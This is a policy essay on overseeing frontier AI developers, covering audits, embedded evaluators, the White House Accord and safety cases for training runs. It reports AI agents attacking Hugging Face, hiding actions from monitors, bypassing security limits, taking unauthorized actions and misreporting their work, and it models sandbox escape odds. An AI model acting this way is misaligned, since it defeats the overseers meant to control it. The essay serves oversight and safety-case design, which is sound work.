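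Better algorithms are a problem for both, because they let a company progress faster without using more chips. Regulators could also measure the models themselves. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time and proposed using this to measure pace. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a lower figure means a model predicts text better. Perplexity would reflect better pretraining algorithms, which a count of chip-hours cannot do, but would miss most gains from reinforcement learning and tools. The AI Futures Project would use a broader index of capabilities to adjust its limits.

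Limits on a few American companies would also leave much computing power unregulated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Few owners of the remaining compute are likely to be close to the frontier, but some could rent their chips to a company that is.

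The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that compute limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect, and slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the one-year delay Larsen and Dean expect from a 15 percent cap could use up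 most of the American lead.

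## Auditing the company from inside

Compute logs can show that a company ran 50,000 AI agents last month, but not whether anyone read the alerts those agents set off. To find that out, someone has to examine how the company works. A process audit is an outside check of whether a company's safety procedures are adequate and whether its staff follow them. An embedded evaluator does similar work from inside the company, with continuing access to its people, systems and records. In 2026 two American states, the White House and the largest developers all endorsed outside checks, but they have settled little about what an outsider may see and publish.

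### How a process audit works

An auditor needs a standard to judge against, or the findings are only opinions. The standard can come from a law, an industry body or the company's own safety framework. Suppose a developer has promised that no agent will reach the internet unless a monitoring program is running, and that a person will review every serious alert within a day. The auditor has to ask whether these rules would keep agents under control if everyone followed them, and whether everyone does. Boeing, for example, had good written procedures for managing safety, but its production workers had never heard of them.

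To check compliance with the monitoring rule, the auditor would want a complete list of agent runs, the monitor's logs, the code that connects the two, and time with the engineers who were on duty. The auditor should also choose which runs to examine, because a company will tend to pick runs without obvious problems.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 of the 50,000 runs at random. If 1 percent of all runs broke the rule, the chance of a sample with no violations would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample is therefore good evidence that violations are rarer than 1 percent. But 1 percent of 50,000 is 500 runs, and a single agent that escapes can do a lot of damage. The auditor can use a random sample to estimate how careful the company usually is, but has to look at the riskiest runs and try to get past the monitor to learn about the worst cases.

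Reviews of AI companies have often relied on documents and conversations. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents, including another Anthropic team's draft critique of the report. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also used five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewing this kind of material is a good way to test a company's argument, but the company wrote most of the evidence.

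Auditors should report which rule the company broke, how often and why. A manager can see what to fix from "Staff reviewed 41 of 60 alerts on time because nobody works weekends", but not from "oversight needs strengthening". Managers usually see the report first so that they can correct factual errors. It should then go to someone who can overrule them, such as the board or a regulator. The company needs a deadline for fixing the problem, and the auditor needs to repeat the test afterwards.

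Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. AVERI, a group launched in January 2026 under a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for this purpose. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's framework has 47 co-authors, who argue that credible audits depend on deep access. With such a scale, a company could not present a week of interviews as a full inspection.

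### A yearly visit or a desk in the building

Yearly audits produce reports that are easy to compare from one year to the next, and the auditors don't stay long enough to grow close to the staff. This schedule suits procedures that change slowly, such as who may approve a training run, but is too infrequent for the models themselves. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and an auditor who came every January would not have examined any of them until months after staff could have started using them. A company that knows the audit date can also make its practices look better beforehand.

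An embedded evaluator can ask about an odd event on the day it happens. One with access to OpenAI's research environment might have pressed for an explanation of the warning signs in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. But being on site doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will recognize a warning sign. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw acid on the reactor for years without understanding what it meant.

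METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of particular models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included only the private details that the companies had approved. The periodic schedule suits continuous development, but a company can decline to take part next time.

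A regulator could use both methods. Embedded evaluators would follow daily work, and a different firm would visit once a year to check the company and whether the evaluators had become too comfortable there.

### What governments have asked for

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

California has started by regulating the auditors. Together, SB 813 and AB 1405 create a registry of evaluators and set standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This order is sensible, because if a state required audits before deciding who was qualified to do them, much of the work would go to whoever was cheapest or most agreeable.

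The federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal;
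- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls, monitoring and detection;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

This was a change of direction for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ideological leanings. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

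The accord is well designed in some respects, since it covers training as well as deployment, and bad news goes to directors as well as the managers whose work is in question. But as National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify who counts as independent, which methods an auditor should use or whether anyone must publish the results. It also creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

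The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees some of this looseness as an advantage. Companies can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. FTC action is plausible, but officials would have trouble proving that a company had broken such a vague promise.

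On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. This order is a little odd, since the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. Some may help write the standards and then judge whether the company has followed them.

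### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since granted quite different access.

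Anthropic announced its arrangement in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

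Other evaluators get less access than METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

The freedom to talk about redactions matters because it lets readers take missing evidence into account. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed knew that some evidence had been redacted, so they could trust the conclusions a little less.

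OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the alignment tests OpenAI uses after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

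| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may criticize |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
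| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing about models that exist only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

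OpenAI's terms give assessors more access than most outside testers used to get. Assessors may see source code and training data when an evaluation requires them, according to the company announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They still see far less than an employee does: none of the four firms can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, the station's network, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

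OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is probably the worst of the terms, because an engineer who has noticed something wrong and is afraid to say so internally cannot talk to Apollo without the company finding out.

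Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

thezvi complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is slightly harsh on Transluce, which will judge how good the company's tests are, but it's mostly right. The evaluators will examine models and tests rather than the people and decisions around them. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, and the agreed scope does not include this. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. That claim will be more convincing if METR also carries out a broader assessment of OpenAI's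 monitoring, on which the two have only a preliminary agreement.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

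*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for pooling. It reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

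The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that pooled payment would have been enough on its own. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgment about how an AI company handles warnings. Still, a regulator could assign AI auditors from a list and send a second team to repeat some of their tests.

METR avoids part of the problem by refusing money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic does not consider evaluators independent if they hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to refuse because donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Some of this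 support allegedly comes indirectly from a donor whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, but Protos, which reported the claim, did not verify it.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Accounting rules would prohibit much of this, and the rules for resident inspectors at nuclear plants are stricter too. But METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so the ties have evidently not silenced it. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access is a more serious problem, and only a law that gives evaluators a right of entry would solve it.

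Staffing will get harder as more companies hire auditors. Business Standard reports that METR had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having the money. Job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year. Placing six evaluators at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, about as many as METR's whole staff then. Consulting firms could supply some of the evaluators, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture's AI business. These firms' auditors know how to check whether a company follows a procedure, but they'd have to learn how to tell whether a model behaves well only when it's being tested.

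Companies also worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out. A company can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company devices that never leave the premises, as OpenAI did in a pilot that summer. With that precaution, security is a poor reason to deny evaluators all access to records.

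### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter about what had happened. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation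 that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejected this account the next day. Its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company had never fired anyone for doing so. In the full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and the contracts followed in that time.

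Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared. A company is entitled to punish real leaks. But the remaining employees have seen colleagues who worked closely with evaluators lose their jobs for reasons the company will not explain, and many will surely say less as a result. Anthropic's arrangement is a partial remedy because it names the subjects staff may not discuss with METR. OpenAI could do the same and let assessors hold private interviews, which METR has asked all developers to allow. Any law that requires audits should protect employees who speak to the auditor in good faith.

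### Do rules on management change results?

Auditing a company's procedures makes sense only if better procedures lead to better results. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar enough that one solution suits them all, and setting a target works when the regulator can measure the result. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, requiring firms to plan may be the best option.

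Frontier AI fits that description well. Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed barriers, and that regulators should instead use something like a leash, which lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. The analogy is useful because it includes a supervisor, who is missing when a law asks for safety plans that nobody checks.

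In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether such rules work. During the 1980s and 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, required a certified planner to approve each plan, but did not require the factory to carry it out. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how their reported toxic releases changed in states with and without these laws. This comparison accounts for national trends, such as cleaner technology, that would have reduced pollution anyway.

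Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by about 30 percent more than other plants, a large effect for laws that mostly required paperwork. The effect lasted only about six years, perhaps because factories found the easy savings first. The plants also reported the figures themselves, and states that passed such laws may have differed from the rest in other ways. Measurement is a worse problem for AI, because developers have no measure as simple as the pounds of chemicals a plant releases. Plant managers also save money when they waste fewer chemicals, while an AI developer that finds a fault in its monitoring may have to slow down its research to fix it.

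Other studies are less encouraging. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable firms outside the program. Responsible Care had no outside verification or real penalties at the time, so a company could join for the reputation and change very little. The White House Accord improves on this by having outside auditors, but it also lacks real penalties.

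Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) found that some Australian mining companies had good safety systems and committed executives, but workers at certain mines distrusted management and treated the system as a form-filling exercise. An auditor who read only the forms would have missed the problem.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found that American facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Together with Bennear's results, this suggests that planning rules work best when officials keep up the pressure after companies submit their first plans. It also helps to answer Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned in the Jefferson Public Radio article that companies do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the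 law requires it. They probably do, but the chemical companies also did little without a requirement.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside the largest American banks. These examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers all year. They have more power than the AI evaluators, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. It must give them the records they ask for, and anyone who lies to them commits a crime. When examiners find a fault, they formally demand a correction, and their agency can follow with fines or restrictions on the bank's business. METR has no power to compel anything, but it can tell the public what it found, whereas the bank examiners' findings are secret.

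Even with all these powers, examiners can become too gentle. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press them on problems. The examiners were formally independent, and the banks did not pay their salaries, but they still developed the habits that come from working closely with a company and relying on it for information.

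The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is an even better warning, because supervisors had already found many of the bank's faults. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. Customers lost confidence and withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

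In a review of its supervision published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also strongly criticized its own supervisors. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Fed's supervision had not kept up. In late 2021, supervisors found serious weaknesses in the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and in 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and the Fed was still preparing a stronger enforcement action. Staff told the reviewers that in earlier years they had come under pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

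The bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk model so that its exposure to interest rates looked smaller, instead of reducing the exposure. An AI developer whose model fails a safety test could similarly rewrite the test, so auditors should always ask what changed when a good result follows a bad one.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had still not taken that enforcement action more than a year after finding serious faults. Frontier developers are growing faster than the bank did, so their auditors will need deadlines of days or weeks, and a rule specifying what the company must stop doing if it misses one.

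### When outsiders find real faults

Outside evaluators have already found faults at Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. They found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with all of their users' permissions.

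These exercises were small, but the evaluators worked under good conditions, with a specific system to attack and enough expertise to do it. At OpenAI they could also read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. An auditor who had only asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have been told, truthfully, that it did. Sampling the monitor's records might also have missed the problem, because the hidden actions might never have been recorded. An auditor should therefore test whether the logs are complete before sampling them.

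Evaluators can also find faults in a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the way the company had interpreted the answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. This criticism looks stronger now, because in November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR could criticize the report publicly because it had the right to publish an unfavorable review.

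The follow-up to findings is less satisfactory. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer exercise, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs. Repeating the same attacks would probably take a few days, and future contracts should require it.

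The faults in the monitoring systems were also fairly easy to act on, since a company loses little by fixing its own security. It would lose far more if a finding called for delaying a training run by a month, and a developer that can end the evaluator's access would be tempted to draw out a dispute over it. Publishing how many findings each company has left unresolved past their deadlines, which bank supervisors do not do, would at least make such disputes harder to hide.

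## Safety cases before and during training

With a safety case, a company has to show that a training run is safe enough before it goes ahead. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the company has to delay the run. Without a safety case, an outside evaluator who wants a delay has to show that something is wrong with the run.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case covers a system only in a given setting, and its writers must be able to defend it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It has four parts. On an oil platform, an operator might use them to show that workers could survive a fire:

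- The claim is that everyone on board can shelter in the living quarters for an hour, until rescuers arrive.
- The argument is that the walls hold back the heat for that long, the vents close when detectors sense smoke, and workers can reach the quarters by two separate routes.
- The evidence includes fire tests on the walls, maintenance records for the vents and timed drills.
- The conditions are that no more than 200 people are on board, staff test the vents every week, and the fire pumps start automatically.

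Companies that only collect test results tend to leave out the argument that those results show the system is safe. A fire test shows how long a wall lasts, but workers behind that wall can still die if smoke comes through the vents. The conditions a safety case assumes matter most for anything that keeps changing. A case that assumes fewer than 230 people on board no longer applies when 230 are on board, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

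### Windscale, Piper Alpha and the burden of proof

Britain began licensing commercial reactors after a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The standard conditions of a British nuclear licence require an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits that keep the operation safe. These limits serve much the same purpose as an American reactor's technical specifications.

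The method spread to the North Sea because of the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. On 6 July, maintenance workers on the oil and gas platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump when another one failed. Gas escaped and exploded. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Smoke filled the living quarters, where many of the crew were waiting for helicopters that could not land. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines for some time after the first explosion.

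Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the explosion, and Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. He also wanted a new regulator, because the Department of Energy was responsible for both safety and oil production. Under regulations passed in 1992, nobody may operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must revise the case when the installation changes materially.

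This shifted the burden of proof to the operator when a risk is uncertain. Previously, an inspector who suspected that smoke could fill a platform's living quarters had to find a rule that the platform was breaking. Now the operator has to explain why the smoke would stay out, and the regulator can reject the case if the explanation is poor. Britain has had no offshore disaster on this scale since, but operators also improved their equipment, and nobody can fully separate the two effects.

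### The Nimrod review

A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. About a year earlier, BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find dangers like this one.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of producing documents to support that assumption. BAE Systems left unresolved around 40 percent of the hazards it had listed, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing the name "safety case"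 with "risk case", and wanted the documents to be short and written by people who knew the aircraft.

AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A company that has already reserved the chips and announced a launch date wants to conclude that its model is safe, and its staff can find some test results to support that conclusion. Someone outside the project needs to look for flaws in the safety case, with enough time and access to find them.

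### From releasing a model to continuing its training

Frontier developers have long accepted that some test results should stop training as well as release. The company policies that METR reviewed in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further, as thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, noted with approval. It called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

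Frequent tests matter because abilities can appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Developers who tested at every doubling of compute would run at least two tests during that increase.

That schedule works for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning. If a model's pretraining took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its first round of reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁵, then, leaving aside any improvement in algorithms, total compute doubles when the round has used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first required test therefore comes 80 percent of the way through the round, after weeks of reinforcement learning.

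*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the two questions need separate answers. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. The decision not to release Astra did not settle whether that further training would be safe.

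#### What OpenAI says a company should argue

On 28 September, two months after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines call for in three areas.

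For alignment training, the company should be able to argue that it isn't teaching the model to cheat. People and AI agents check the training tasks, and graders penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. Staff track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested and block the run if the rate reaches a level they have set. Automated graders must not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If they scored that reasoning, the model could learn to write harmless reasoning that doesn't match what it does.

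To test containment, the company should keep trying to break out of its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents work. It should use checkpoints from frontier training runs for these attacks, after analysing the danger of doing so. It should also attack every service that agents can reach, including stored copies of web pages.

A live monitoring system should catch nearly all harmful actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before any harm is done. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter.

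The guidelines also ask for written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run could go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The company should be able to return the model to an earlier version.

OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases. Seven weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced them. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at this stage, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring.

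This division is sensible, because a sandbox can contain a badly behaved model and good behavior is hardest to establish halfway through training. The approval process is weaker, because OpenAI's own leaders approve the run, whereas a North Sea operator has to persuade an official who gains nothing from the oil. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

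### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and improve alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

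Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. AI is now overtaking people in one field after another, so he wants developers to go slowly enough to do these things well. He still opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from AI. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

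The delay puts Anthropic at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped some training for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. This time the company waited before a run, with no accident to force the decision, which is much closer to how a safety case should work.

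But the decision to resume depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic could answer much of it by publishing the results it needs to see in January and having METR, whose staff already work inside the company, confirm that it got them.

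### A short safety case for one run

A hypothetical company wants to train a coding model with reinforcement learning for four weeks. It claims that the run will not cause serious harm to anyone outside the company. The claim holds only if the training cluster has no internet connection, agents use only the tools on a fixed list, the monitor is always running, and nobody uses the model for other work. The numbers in this table are invented.

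| Step in the argument | Evidence before the run | Observation that voids the case |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | People and AI agents checked the tasks, and graders penalize known tricks | Staff find that a trick has been earning high scores |
| Agents cannot get out of the cluster | The company's best model tried for two weeks and failed | An agent receives a reply from any outside system |
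| Staff would stop an agent that got out | The monitor caught 95 percent of staged escapes in time | It catches fewer than 90 percent in a weekly repeat, or the logs have a gap |
| The model stays within the range that the tests covered | Smaller runs on the same tasks predict its scores | A checkpoint is better at hacking than the model that attacked the cluster |

The last row matters because a failed attack on the cluster is good evidence only that the cluster can withstand models no better at hacking than the attacker. Once the model in training is better than the attacker, it should attack a copy of the cluster before the run continues.

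The steps also depend on each other. Suppose the agents attempt tasks 2 million times and try to escape in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, which makes 200 escape attempts. If the cluster stops 99 percent of them and the monitor catches 95 percent of the rest, the chance that at least one gets past both is about 10 percent (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), which may already be too high. If the method that gets an agent out of the cluster also hides it from the monitor, the chance is 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The company therefore has to argue that the two safeguards would fail for different reasons. Outside testers found last summer that agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of actions from its monitoring.

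thezvi wants companies to treat any attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Investigating each attempt is a good idea, but a rule that voided the case after a single one would probably end this run on the first day. The case should state how many attempts the company expects, and a much higher number should void it.

When any of these observations occurs, software should pause the run without waiting for a manager. The company then has to rewrite the case and get it approved again, because part of the argument was wrong even if the fault has been repaired. It should also rewrite the case before it adds a tool or a new kind of task, and before employees start using a checkpoint for real work. That last change needs a different claim because the model will be outside the cluster.

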